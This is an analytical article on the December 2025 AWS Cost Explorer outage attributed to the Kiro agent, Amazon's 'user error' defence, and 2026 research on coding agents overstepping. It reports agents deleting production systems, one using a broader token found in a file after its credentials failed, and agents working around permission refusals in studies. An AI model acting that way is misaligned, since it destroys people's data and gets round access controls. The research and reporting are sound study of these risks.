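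CloudFormation deletes the servers first, because they depend on the other two resources, and customers start to see errors within minutes. CloudFormation then saves a snapshot of the database and deletes the original. All this takes perhaps half an hour.

Then the deletion gets stuck. Months earlier, a colleague had added a network connection by hand, outside the template, and attached the stack's firewall rules to it. AWS will not delete rules that are still in use, and its advice on failed deletions describes almost exactly this case. Someone has to find the connection and work out whether anything else needs it, which might take an hour but could easily take longer. AWS's *Stack from CloudFormation Template*, a reference page for customers who pay AWS to run their systems, lists an expected duration of 240 minutes for deleting a stack that has failed to delete.

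Recreating the stack takes about another 20 minutes. AWS says much of that time goes to configuring each resource and checking that it works. In Classmethod's three-minute test, waiting for the component that attaches a role to a server took up more than two minutes.

CloudFormation now reports success and the website loads, but every chart is empty because the template described the database without its contents. This happens to real teams often enough that Britain's Ministry of Justice keeps written instructions for cases where someone removes a single setting and Terraform replaces a database with an empty one. The first step is to connect to the database and check that it is empty.

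The engineers still have the snapshot, but they cannot load it into the new database. AWS's *Restoring to a DB instance* explains that a restore always creates another database. That typically takes a few minutes, and then someone must point the servers to the restored database. Including the time to discover the problem and find the right snapshot, this step might take an hour.

The restored database accepts connections before most of its data has arrived. AWS copies the data in the background, or when a program first asks for it. The first read of each block adds a delay, which AWS measured in single to double-digit milliseconds. At ten milliseconds per block, a report that read 100,000 blocks one after another would be delayed by almost 17 minutes.

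The servers' caches are empty as well. A cache keeps recent answers in fast memory so that the database does not have to produce them again. While the caches are empty, every request goes to the database when it is slowest, so the engineers let customers back in gradually. Meanwhile, they load the spending records that piled up during the outage. Before reopening fully, they compare some customers' totals with their invoices.

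| Step in the hypothetical teardown | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Delete the servers, save a snapshot and delete the database | 30 minutes |
| Find and clear what is blocking the deletion | 1 hour |
| Create the stack again | 20 minutes |
| Discover the empty database and restore the snapshot | 1 hour |
| Load the data and refill the caches | 3 hours |
| Process the backlog, check totals and reopen | 1 hour 30 minutes |

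The total is 7 hours 20 minutes. The original plan, to delete the stack and create it again, accounts for only 50 minutes of that. If clearing the blocked deletion took four hours instead of one, the total would pass ten hours.

A missing snapshot would make things worse, because the engineers would have to start from an older backup and replay the log of every change since then. In an example from AWS, restoring a database to its 10 p.m. state from a 7 p.m. backup means applying three hours of logs, which takes longer if they contain more changes.

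A real case from February 2026 took longer still. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the blogger alexeyondata describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped the live infrastructure of an online course platform while working with Terraform. This deleted two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automated snapshots. AWS support helped restore the database, and the full recovery took about 24 hours.

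Thirteen hours is therefore an unremarkable recovery time for a deleted production system. This slightly supports the sources' account, since engineers can often undo a wrong setting within minutes of finding it. But long outages have many causes, including the software fault behind the one in October 2025.

### The missing technical details

No public account establishes what task the engineers gave Kiro. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times article, the engineers allowed Kiro to carry out "certain changes", and a senior employee, speaking of both alleged incidents together, referred to "an issue". flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* states that the agent "was asked to fix a bug in Cost Explorer". That is a reasonable guess, but the issue could equally have been an alarm, a failed software release or an out-of-date setting.

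Kiro's assigned task matters because Cost Explorer may already have been partly broken. If it was, the deletion prolonged or worsened an existing failure, and some of the 13-hour interruption might have happened anyway. If Kiro was making a routine change to a healthy system, its actions would have caused the whole interruption.

It is also unclear how much Kiro deleted. "The environment" suggests everything, but the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page refers to "part of the working environment". That page summarises press reports, so its wording is not independent evidence. A service used by customers across AWS's China regions probably consists of many stacks, and deleting one could have stopped the service.

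It is unknown whether any data was lost. Amazon wrote in its February post that the event had no effect on "compute, storage, database" or other services. That refers to the database services AWS sells, so the statement could be true even if Cost Explorer lost its own data. The records of charges presumably survived elsewhere, since AWS needs them to bill customers, so Amazon could probably have rebuilt a lost database by processing them again. That would be slow and might explain the 13 hours, but no source has reported that it happened.

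No one has said how the rebuild went, either. Kiro might have recreated everything correctly and then had to wait for data to load, the rebuild might have failed halfway and left engineers to finish it by hand, or Kiro might have stopped after the deletion. It is therefore a guess to say either that the agent wrecked a system or that it carried out a slow but competent repair.

The most specific technical claim comes from Quinn, who wrote on 18 March that Kiro had "executed a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace in a production environment". He named no source. He may well have heard this from someone inside the company, or he may have inferred it, since CloudFormation is the first tool that anyone familiar with AWS would think of on reading "delete and recreate". His phrase also combines two separate AWS operations. One is deleting a stack, and the other is replacing a resource during an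 update, when CloudFormation normally creates the new resource before deleting the old one. Without the commands that Kiro ran, nobody outside Amazon can tell which operation took place, or whether Kiro used CloudFormation at all.

Amazon's published statements neither confirm nor deny that the agent chose to delete the environment. The company's own explanation is also incomplete, because some person or program must have used the misconfigured role to do something, and Amazon has never said what that was.

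The list of safeguards that Amazon gave Sherwood News after the incident included "resource protection measures", which is a small hint that Amazon lost something it had meant to keep. On AWS, settings with "protection" in their names, such as termination protection, mostly guard against deletion, and a company might well add them after such a loss. But "resource protection measures" is vague enough to cover other measures, and a careful team might turn on deletion safeguards after any incident.

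### What it means for an agent to choose

In its summary of the Financial Times article, The Decoder wrote that Kiro "decided" that deleting and recreating the environment was the best course of action, while GeekWire used the word "determined". Here, both words need only mean that the deletion came from the language model's output and not from an engineer's instructions. They suggest deliberation, but the model could have produced this step without comparing it with any alternative.

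Agents are useful because nobody has to write out the steps beforehand. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Kiro's command-line version and investigates alarms in the system behind Kiro itself. An engineer could not list its queries in advance, because "each result determines the next query". The agent only reads information in 96.9 percent of its actions, and the team can hold the rest for approval. Its job is to diagnose problems, however, and an agent that has to repair something must eventually change it.

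The word "chose" could describe several different events. An engineer might have told Kiro to delete the stack and create it again, in which case the engineer made the choice and Kiro only carried it out. Or the engineer might have asked for a repair and approved a plan from Kiro that included the deletion. Or Kiro might have produced the plan and run it without stopping for approval, using permission that someone had given earlier through its settings.

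The four sources' account, if accurate, rules out a direct instruction to delete the environment. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that it carried out its plan without pausing for approval, although a colleague might say the same of an engineer who approved the plan without reading it. Amazon's phrase "user error" fits all three versions. The company came closest to addressing the matter when it told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That is a judgment about which problem mattered, and it leaves open whether a person or the agent came up with the deletion.

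Quinn sarcastically translated Amazon's position as "the AI did exactly what it was told to do", but Amazon has not claimed in any published statement that an engineer told Kiro to delete anything. That would have been a much stronger defence of the product than blaming a misconfigured role.

The plan may not have been absurd. Deleting a stack and starting again is common and often sound advice when a test system gets stuck, and language models are trained on a lot of it. If nothing in Kiro's instructions or the output of its commands marked the system as live, the model had little information to lead it to a less destructive repair. Rebuilding even a live system is sometimes right if engineers have a tested backup and a second copy to serve customers in the meantime. The reports do not establish whether the Cost Explorer team had either.

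## How the agent had the power to act, and the argument over user error

If Kiro deleted a live environment, as the four sources say, AWS must have accepted its request to do so. In explaining the interruption, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That would explain why AWS accepted the request, but not why nobody stopped the command before it reached AWS. Kiro has its own approval prompt, and employees said that a second person would normally have to approve such changes.

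### From an engineer's role to a deleted stack

Suppose the company with the spending charts keeps two stacks, charts-test and charts-production. An engineer who wants to work on the test copy signs in to AWS and takes on a role. AWS sends back temporary credentials, which are keys that stop working after some hours. These stay on the engineer's computer, where programs the engineer runs can generally use them.

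The engineer then starts Kiro, which can use the same keys. AWS's *Privacy and security* says the agent may access AWS credentials stored in the user's environment.

After some investigation, the language model produces a command to delete charts-production. Kiro's software checks whether the engineer has already approved commands of that kind. If not, it displays the command and waits for approval. When the command runs, a program on the engineer's computer signs the request with the engineer's keys and sends it to AWS.

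AWS checks that the keys are genuine and that the role allows this action on this stack. If the role covers only charts-test, AWS refuses, and the error message goes back to the model, which may then produce a different command. But if whoever wrote the role allowed the deletion of every stack whose name starts with "charts", which can take a single asterisk in the role's settings, AWS deletes the production stack. AWS does not ordinarily check whether a person or an agent composed the command, or whether deleting the stack is a sensible way to do the job.

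Amazon employees described a similar arrangement to the Financial Times, saying that the company treated its AI tools as "an extension of an operator". Most programs on an engineer's computer work this way, but a team can give an agent a narrower role than its user has. AWS suggests that Kiro users consider a separate AWS profile to isolate the agent's access. The team behind Kiro's servers also limits the access of the agent that investigates its alarms. Somarouthu writes that this agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and that an engineer reads its diagnosis and decides what to do. If the agent tried to delete a stack, AWS would block it, even if the engineer on duty had permission to delete the stack.

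Somarouthu wrote in August 2026, eight months after the Cost Explorer interruption. It is unclear whether that interruption led the team to choose read-only access.

Amazon has not said who misconfigured the role. It told The Stack that an engineer "was using" the role, but someone else may have written it, since in many companies a security or platform team writes the roles and other engineers only use them. In that case, the "user" in "user error" may not be the person who started Kiro. It is also unclear who expected the permissions to be narrower. An engineer who did not know that the role gave access to production would have had less reason to watch the agent closely.

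### Three separate safeguards

The Financial Times described two safeguards that might have stopped the deletion: an approval prompt in Kiro, which one person can answer, and a separate practice at Amazon of having a second person approve an engineer's changes. Accounts of the incident often treat the two as one. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, for example, states that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, which the Financial Times did not report.

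Kiro's prompt appears on the engineer's screen, and the engineer can turn it off. The role's limits apply inside AWS, whether or not anyone is watching. A second person's approval depends on company rules and involves a colleague who may be less rushed. The table shows what each side said about these three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Employees' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's approval prompt | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" | By default Kiro asks before any action; users configure what it may do |
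| The limits of the role | AI tools had the same permissions as their operator | The role was misconfigured and broader than expected |
| A second person's approval | Not required in these two cases, though it normally would be | Now mandatory for production access |

The two sides do not contradict each other on any of these safeguards. On the prompt, Amazon described how the product works by default, while the senior employee described what the engineers did. Amazon has announced a new rule on approval by a second person but has not described the old one.

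The employees said a second approval would "normally" be required, which suggests that Amazon already had such a practice but that it did not apply to these engineers. Their role may have exempted them, or the practice may have covered changes to code but let engineers run commands directly when repairing a live service.

A team can also let an agent run commands without approval but still require a person to review its changes. AWS's DevOps blog describes a setup in which Kiro runs unattended, with permission to edit files and run commands unprompted. It fixes a fault by editing a separate copy of the code or the CloudFormation template, and a developer reads the proposed change before it goes live.

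### What Kiro asked permission to do

Amazon claims that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action." Whether the product's documentation supports this depends on which version of Kiro the engineers were using.

The claim is nearly right for the terminal version. AWS's *Managing tool permissions*, a page updated on 8 January 2026, lists built-in tools for reading files, writing files, running commands and calling AWS services. By default, only the reading tool is "trusted", so Kiro can use it without asking. The rest need the user's approval each time. AWS's *Built-in Tools* gave matching defaults in October 2025 for the Amazon Q command-line program that became Kiro CLI. The same rule very probably applied in mid-December, since it was in place both before and after the interruption. An agent trying to delete a stack would have triggered a prompt unless someone had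 changed the settings.

The documentation for the editor is more confusing. According to AWS's *Autopilot*, updated on 18 December 2025, the default mode lets the agent edit code and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". Read alone, that contradicts Amazon's statement. But by April 2026, AWS's *Privacy and security* stated more specifically that, by default, Kiro requires approval before running any command. The August version applies this rule in Autopilot too, where only file changes go ahead without review.

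If the editor already worked that way in December, it could have rewritten a dozen files without approval but would have stopped before running a deletion command. An edited CloudFormation template would not have affected Cost Explorer until someone submitted it. The April copy dates from four months after the interruption, so the rule may not have existed in December. Amazon's engineers may also have used an internal build with different defaults.

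Amazon's phrase "any action" is an exaggeration, because by default the terminal version could read files without asking and the editor could change them without asking. But for the commands that matter here, Amazon's claim is right for the terminal version and probably right for the editor.

Users could easily change these defaults. In the terminal version, they could respond to a prompt by trusting that tool for the rest of the session, or type one command to trust every tool. The editor had a list of trusted commands. According to AWS's security page, it compared the start of each command with patterns the user had entered. A user who trusted everything beginning with "aws cloudformation" to avoid approving requests to list stacks would therefore also have trusted requests to delete them. Kiro 1.0 later replaced this system with rules for whole classes of operation. AWS's *Capability-based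 permissions* describes this as finer control over what the agent can do.

Developers may turn off approval prompts simply because routine confirmations interrupt their work. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on a team at an unnamed company who had done this with their coding agents. Their computers also held credentials that could reach production databases, and two of the agents deleted production tables during legitimate debugging. The company lost no data because the tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, but nothing in the setup would have protected an important table. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work at Bluebear Security, a security company, and present the case as an illustration without releasing the records behind it, though the reason for disabling approvals will be familiar to people who use such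 tools.

Neither side has said whether the engineer approved the deletion. The phrase "without intervention" could still apply if the engineer approved it without reading it, and a survey reported by TechTarget gives some idea of how common that might be. Of 1,100 developers, 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, yet only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. However, committing code is different from approving a command, and SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code.

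A more sympathetic explanation comes from Quinn's February 2026 column in The Register. LowEndBox's *The New Reality* reproduces the column's version of events, in which the user was "mistakenly in a production environment" when Kiro tore down and replaced a CloudFormation stack. An engineer who believed the stack was a test copy might well have approved its deletion, and a role that unexpectedly reached production would match Amazon's description. But Quinn pieced this version together from Reddit posts, comments on the incident and Amazon's blog post, so we would expect it to fit what Amazon said. This version is probably also the origin of his more confident statement about CloudFormation in March.

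The engineer's broad role does not show whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion. According to the documentation, Kiro's prompts depend on the user's settings in Kiro, and it does not indicate that a more powerful AWS role would suppress them. Amazon mentioned the prompt and the role together when it answered the Financial Times, which reported that Kiro asks by default "but" that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A reader could easily conclude that the permissions let Kiro skip the prompt, and Gizmodo's account reads that way. In its explanation, Amazon did not say whether Kiro asked and someone approved the deletion of a live environment, or whether Kiro did not ask, probably because someone had changed a setting.

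### Amazon's argument for "user error, not AI error"

Amazon's argument is persuasive because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a bad command, or that a tired engineer will never type one. A well-designed system therefore rejects bad commands. If the role had been correctly limited, AWS would have rejected the deletion, the engineers would have seen an error message, and customers would have kept using Cost Explorer. Amazon adds that it would have made no difference whether the command came from an AI tool or a person.

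According to the four sources, Kiro had a task and the necessary permissions, and it used those permissions. They do not allege that it got around a control. Amazon is right that this was not an "AI autonomy issue" if that term means an agent escaping its limits.

Two outsiders quoted by TechTarget support parts of this argument. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, called AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries", which is a good reason to rely on permissions. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. But Middleton was talking about how much access AWS gives its engineers in general, which puts the fault more with the company's practices than with one user's mistake.

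Amazon's argument also assumes that the engineers did not need permission to delete anything in production, but some production work requires it. A team that replaces worn-out servers or rebuilds stacks needs a role that can delete them, and an agent using that role could delete the wrong one even if nothing was misconfigured. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that this was not the situation in December, though Amazon has not said which permissions were excessive.

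A broad role does not delete anything by itself, and this one might have been too broad for months without doing any harm. According to the sources, the interruption happened when an agent produced a plan to delete a live environment and carried it out. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same mistake, but replied, "The thing is, though, that they didn't." The interruption required both that plan and a role broad enough to allow it, so Amazon's evidence about the role doesn't support its claim that the cause was "not AI".

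If an engineer had typed the deletion by hand, the role would still have been too broad, and narrowing it would still have been the best fix. But hardly anyone would say the engineer's decision to delete a production system had nothing to do with the outage.

AWS had described this kind of event as a risk of using Kiro. AWS's *Security considerations*, updated on 18 November 2025, about a month before the interruption, warns that Kiro may interpret requests in unexpected ways and could delete AWS resources, possibly affecting production. For example, if asked to "optimize" some servers, the agent might shut down ones that are running. According to the same page, users should never let Kiro run without prompts in production, and "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." The warning supports Amazon's case for user error, since an engineer who ignored it made a mistake, but it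 also shows that AWS understood unexpected behaviour by the agent to be part of the danger.

Amazon could reply that a root cause, in engineering, is the thing one can fix, because a review after an outage is supposed to prevent the next one. Narrowing the role's permissions would block the same deletion by Kiro, another agent or a careless colleague. Improving only Kiro would leave other programs able to misuse the role. Better instructions also make a language model less likely to produce a bad plan but don't rule it out, whereas AWS applies a role's limits every time.

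This is a good reason to fix the role first, but a weaker reason to say that the AI was not a cause, because Amazon makes Kiro and can fix Kiro too. It could, for instance, make Kiro ask before every deletion, regardless of what the user has chosen to trust. A team can also decide not to let an agent make repairs on a live service. Amazon was also writing for the public, and a newspaper reader will take "not AI" to mean that the AI did not do it. A claim that the role was the most important thing to fix would have been easier to defend.

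The objection depends on the four sources being right, because "user error" would be a fair summary if an engineer had told Kiro to delete that environment.

### What the remedies imply

Besides introducing peer review, staff training and "resource protection measures", Amazon presumably narrowed the role, although its published statements do not mention doing so.

The Decoder commented that adding these measures only after the incidents "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. The timing alone proves little, because peer review is a natural response to user error, and companies often tighten several controls after an incident even when one fault explains it.

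Amazon made review mandatory in response to the outage, which suggests that it also saw a problem in letting one engineer access production alone. If the misconfigured role had been the only problem, correcting it and checking similar roles would have been enough. The new requirement is consistent with what employees said about the missing second approval, and it makes the failure look less like one person's error and more like a gap in the company's procedures.

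How well the new rule would have worked in December depends on what the reviewer sees. A colleague who approves access at the start of a repair cannot object to a deletion that the agent has not yet proposed, but might notice that the role is too broad or ask why the engineer needs access to production. In the setup described on AWS's DevOps blog, the developer reads the finished change, which would show a deleted database. Amazon has not said whether its rule includes such a check.

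None of the remedies Amazon announced changes Kiro. This fits Amazon's view that the tool worked properly, but it is not evidence for that view, because Amazon had just told the press that the cause was "not AI" and would be unlikely to announce a repair to Kiro even if it needed one. The redesigned permissions in Kiro 1.0 would make it easier to forbid deletions, but AWS presents them as a product improvement, and there is no sign that the interruption prompted them.

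### Quinn and Ginac

Quinn accuses Amazon of damaging its engineers' reputations to avoid admitting that an AI tool might have had a role in an outage. He says Amazon has a pattern of laying off thousands of people, pressing the rest to use AI and then blaming them for supervising it badly. In his view, the company credits AI when the tools work and blames human error when something breaks. He adds that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off.

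Some of this criticism is unfair to Amazon. The company named no engineer, and "misconfigured role" describes a setting as much as a person. Quinn also describes the remedy as peer review of "AI-generated production changes", which is narrower than Amazon's rule about production access. He offers no evidence that the Cost Explorer team was short-staffed or that a missing reviewer had lost their job.

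His comparison with AWS's usual conduct is stronger. Quinn has followed the company for years and praises it for normally taking responsibility for its failures. He could not recall AWS ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. He does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous, but he worries that Amazon did not simply accept that its tool had contributed and list what it was changing. Amazon did list a change, so his complaint is really about the words "not AI", and it is justified if the sources' account is accurate.

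Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, asks instead whether the people responsible for a system still understand it. Ginac is the chief AI officer at TalentGuard, a software company, and a doctoral student at Purdue University. Epistemological debt is his term for the share of a system's behaviour that nobody maintaining it can currently explain. He argues that this share grows when engineers let AI tools work out changes for them. In his account, newcomers never learn how the system works, and their experienced colleagues' knowledge of it goes out of date.

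Ginac uses Amazon as a case study. The company recommended Kiro and closed off alternatives, the tool had access to production, and Amazon added its checks only after the incidents. He reads this sequence as a gap in governance, because a company's usual measures, such as delivery speed and test results, would not have revealed the problem in advance. He says this is an interpretation, one of several that the facts allow. He does not claim that AI-generated code caused any failure, and he makes no claim about what any engineer knew.

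He distinguishes remedies that limit risk from those that build understanding, and puts peer review for production access in the first group. A second person can refuse a request without knowing how Cost Explorer works, but that lack of knowledge can also lead them to approve one they should have refused. This is a useful caution about Amazon's new rule, even for readers who doubt the rest of his theory.

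Ginac's theory fits the December interruption loosely. He writes that Amazon and the press disagree about whether AI wrote the code, but the dispute over Kiro is about an agent's actions on a live system. An ordinary audit of permissions can also find an overly broad role without measuring anyone's understanding. His framework predicts that engineers will take longer to work out what went wrong. The 13-hour figure cannot confirm this, because nobody has said how much of that time went to finding the cause and how much to rebuilding the service. If the engineers watched an agent delete the environment, they probably knew the cause within minutes.

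## Whether any other tool could have done the same

In February, Amazon made two claims that went beyond the misconfigured role. It wrote in its blog post that "the same issue" could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", and it told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If both claims are right, it hardly matters that the tool used in December was Kiro.

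"The same issue" is ambiguous. Most readers will understand Amazon to mean that another tool, or a person, could have caused the same interruption. The phrase could also mean the misconfigured role, but it is too obvious to need saying that an engineer can misconfigure a role whatever tools the team uses.

### What the role allowed

As far as permissions go, any other tool with the same role could have done the same. If the role let Kiro delete the environment, it would also have let an engineer delete it by typing the same command.

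An experiment from November 2026 supports this part of Amazon's claim. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, began without AI. They used a script to make 22 typical mistakes on four database systems, such as deleting a table or running a cleanup meant for a test copy on live data. With full permissions and no backup, every applicable table deletion and mass update permanently destroyed protected records on all four. When the researchers withheld permission to delete tables, the three systems that have user accounts refused the deletions. When they made each vendor's minimum recommended backup beforehand, all the protected records were recovered.

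AWS's October 2025 outage also began with a destructive change by ordinary software, its DNS automation.

But a role does not determine how likely a script, a person or an agent is to send a destructive command.

### Scripts, people and agents

A script runs the commands that someone wrote in it. Suppose the company with the spending charts has a script that restarts its servers every night. If an engineer gives that script a role that can delete the whole production stack, it will still only restart servers, unless a programmer wrote a deletion into it or made an error that amounts to one. The October outage involved such an error, and programmers can correct errors like that once they find them.

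An agent with the same role and the instruction "fix the charts" has no fixed list of commands. Depending on the model's output, it might restart the servers, change a setting or delete the stack. While looking for a solution, it could therefore use excess permissions that a script would never use. For scripts, Amazon's claim is true only in the sense that somebody could have written one that deleted the environment.

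People are a closer match because they also choose commands to reach a loosely stated goal. They too have caused large outages. On 28 February 2017, an engineer working on S3, AWS's file storage service, was investigating why its billing system was slow. According to AWS's public summary, the engineer followed an established procedure to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, and S3 in Northern Virginia took more than four hours to recover.

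AWS responded to the engineer's typing error in 2017 by changing the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and refused any removal that would leave a system with too few. But Amazon announced no change to Kiro after the December interruption. If an engineer's mistake was a reason to improve the tool in 2017, "user error" in 2025 does not rule out a fault in Kiro.

Four weeks before the S3 outage, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted most of the company's live database. The engineer had meant to clear the data from a standby server but ran the command on the main one. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes.

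Agents make the same kind of mistake. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, the course platform that took about 24 hours to recover. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the real resources it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes every resource listed in it. Kaya and colleagues recount that the agent ran this command with an out-of-date state file during a migration. The platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, titled his account *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which is closer to Amazon's explanation of "user error" than to the February article's account.

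Such mix-ups are common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 72 incidents in which agents caused real-world harm. The most common cause, in 23 of them, was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or account.

The PocketOS case of April 2026 is harder to compare with a human slip. A coding agent in the Cursor editor was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system that PocketOS runs for car-rental businesses, when the agent's credentials failed. It found a token with much broader permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and backups. Jer Crane of PocketOS wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its API to delay deletions.

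A script normally stops with an error when its credentials fail, but this agent searched for another way to get access. Amazon could fairly answer that leaving such a powerful token in a file was an access-control failure, and that a hurried engineer might have used it too. But an engineer would at least have had a chance to wonder why a staging task needed someone else's token.

### How often agents overstep

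Dramatic cases like these are easy to remember, so they are a poor guide to how often agents do such things. Several research groups measured that frequency in 2026.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. The study used 69 operations tasks, such as rolling back a release or deleting old files, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether the action would affect a shared or live system. Five combinations of agent and model worked through these instructions in isolated containers, with approval prompts turned off. A program then checked what had changed.

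In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those in which the agents took no action, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 percent. Vague targets caused the most errors. When the instruction named one specific object, agents that acted did so correctly and without overstepping 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

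Telling the agents that the task was on a live or shared system made almost no difference to whether they acted. They acted in 64.0 percent of those runs, compared with 65.5 percent when the possible damage was small. Most experienced engineers would presumably slow down on reading the word "production", but the experiment did not test engineers. Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a stress test of agents working without approval, not a forecast of how often incidents will happen at a company with more safeguards.

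An agent can also overstep when the task is clear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents in the example deleted the passwords as well. The full test had 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) took actions outside the task in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

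Even with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the agent software around it. The phrase "any developer tool" does not account for this difference. Amazon wrote the software around Kiro's model, so it controls a factor that seems to affect how often an agent oversteps.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, tested four agents with five models each and found overstepping in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs. This time OpenHands was the worst, at 36.16 percent on average. The researchers had changed the scoring to count any unrequested new or missing file, and their method favoured scenarios in which an agent had already overstepped. They call the result an elicitation rate, meaning how often they could provoke overstepping, not how often it happens in ordinary use. The agent software again mattered more than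 the model. Neither benchmark included Kiro, and the reversal for OpenHands shows that such rankings are too unstable to guess where Kiro would have placed.

### Real sessions and reported failures

Coding agents do better in ordinary use than on benchmarks, as expected, because benchmarks contain deliberate traps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from public software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and checked samples by hand. Of the 16,118 episodes, 90.5 percent led only to extra work or lost trust for the developer. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to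 reverse.

One of those 11 resembles the event alleged at AWS. A developer wanted to add passwordless sign-in to an application that kept its user accounts in a user pool in Cognito, an AWS service. The agent changed the Terraform configuration in a way that recreated the pool, which destroyed the existing users' data. After the developer complained, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the pool again.

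The deletion was apparently a side effect of changing a setting, the same replacement problem that Terraform users run into. An engineer could easily have made the first mistake, but most engineers who had just wiped the accounts would have checked the next change more carefully.

The low rate of serious damage calls for some caution because Tang and colleagues could only count problems that developers mentioned in the chat, and their public logs underrepresent private company work like Amazon's. The developers also prevented some of the damage. In 91.5 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected. If AWS's engineers did let Kiro work "without intervention", they gave up that protection.

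*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. It rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65 percent of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which may well be the kind of work the AWS engineers were doing. Because users file reports when something goes wrong, these figures do not show how often agents fail.

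### What agents do after a refusal

Amazon's argument depends on the assumption that a correctly limited role would have stopped the deletion. This is almost certain for a script, which has no alternative command to run if AWS refuses the first, but an agent may respond to the refusal by trying a different command.

Kaya and colleagues observed this in the second part of their study, where small language models controlled an agent on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. In one task, the agent had to free disk space but lacked permission to delete or empty whole tables. After being refused, it used a permitted command to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The researchers also hid an administrator's password in a table. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent read the password and used it, usually after a refusal.

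These models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the researchers did not test commercial agents. They also added both analyses after seeing their first results. Still, a commercial product behaved the same way in the PocketOS case. A narrower role would probably have protected Cost Explorer, but an agent with such a role could still do the same damage if it found other credentials or if the commands it was permitted to run were destructive enough.

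Other findings in the study favour Amazon. Restricted permissions eliminated or greatly reduced permanent losses on several systems. More than half of the losses under default permissions involved only a backup copy. Often the task had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy, so the instruction was as much to blame as the agent.

### An attempt to repeat the Kiro incident

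Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the story. They rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as 108 offline simulations, nearly all with a matching version that lacked the reported hazard. For example, one incident involved an agent whose tests had wiped a live database, and in the safe version the tests used a temporary database. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of sessions without it.

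The models behaved similarly when they ran in the same software. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. This supports Amazon's emphasis on the conditions in which a tool works. However, the comparison covers only AI models, so it supports a claim about "any AI agent" better than one about "any developer tool".

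One of the incidents was the deletion that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro. Codex CLI and Claude Code each avoided the deletion in all three of their sessions, and one model avoided it in 30 further sessions. A version that used cloud operations tools was one of the 12 simulations that never produced the reported harm, even after the researchers tried older models and revised the set-up.

This does not clear Kiro. Wang and colleagues worked only from the public reports, which leave out the earlier conversation and the command output that the agent had seen. They say that a failed replication does not show that a report is false. Thirty sessions are also too few to detect a rare event. An agent that deleted one environment in every thousand repairs would get through 30 sessions without a deletion about 97 percent of the time, but at a company of Amazon's size it could still cause an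 outage.

### The missing human comparison

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test whether they are, researchers would need to give people and agents similar tasks and permissions and count the mistakes of each. None of these studies did so. The table shows what each one compared instead.

| Study | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Clear and vague instructions for the same task |
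| Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | Instructions with and without a statement of what the agent may do |
| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | Four agents, each with five models |
| Tang and colleagues | Sessions in an editor and in a terminal |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Kinds of failure and the tasks that led to them |
| Kaya and colleagues | Database systems, models and levels of permission |
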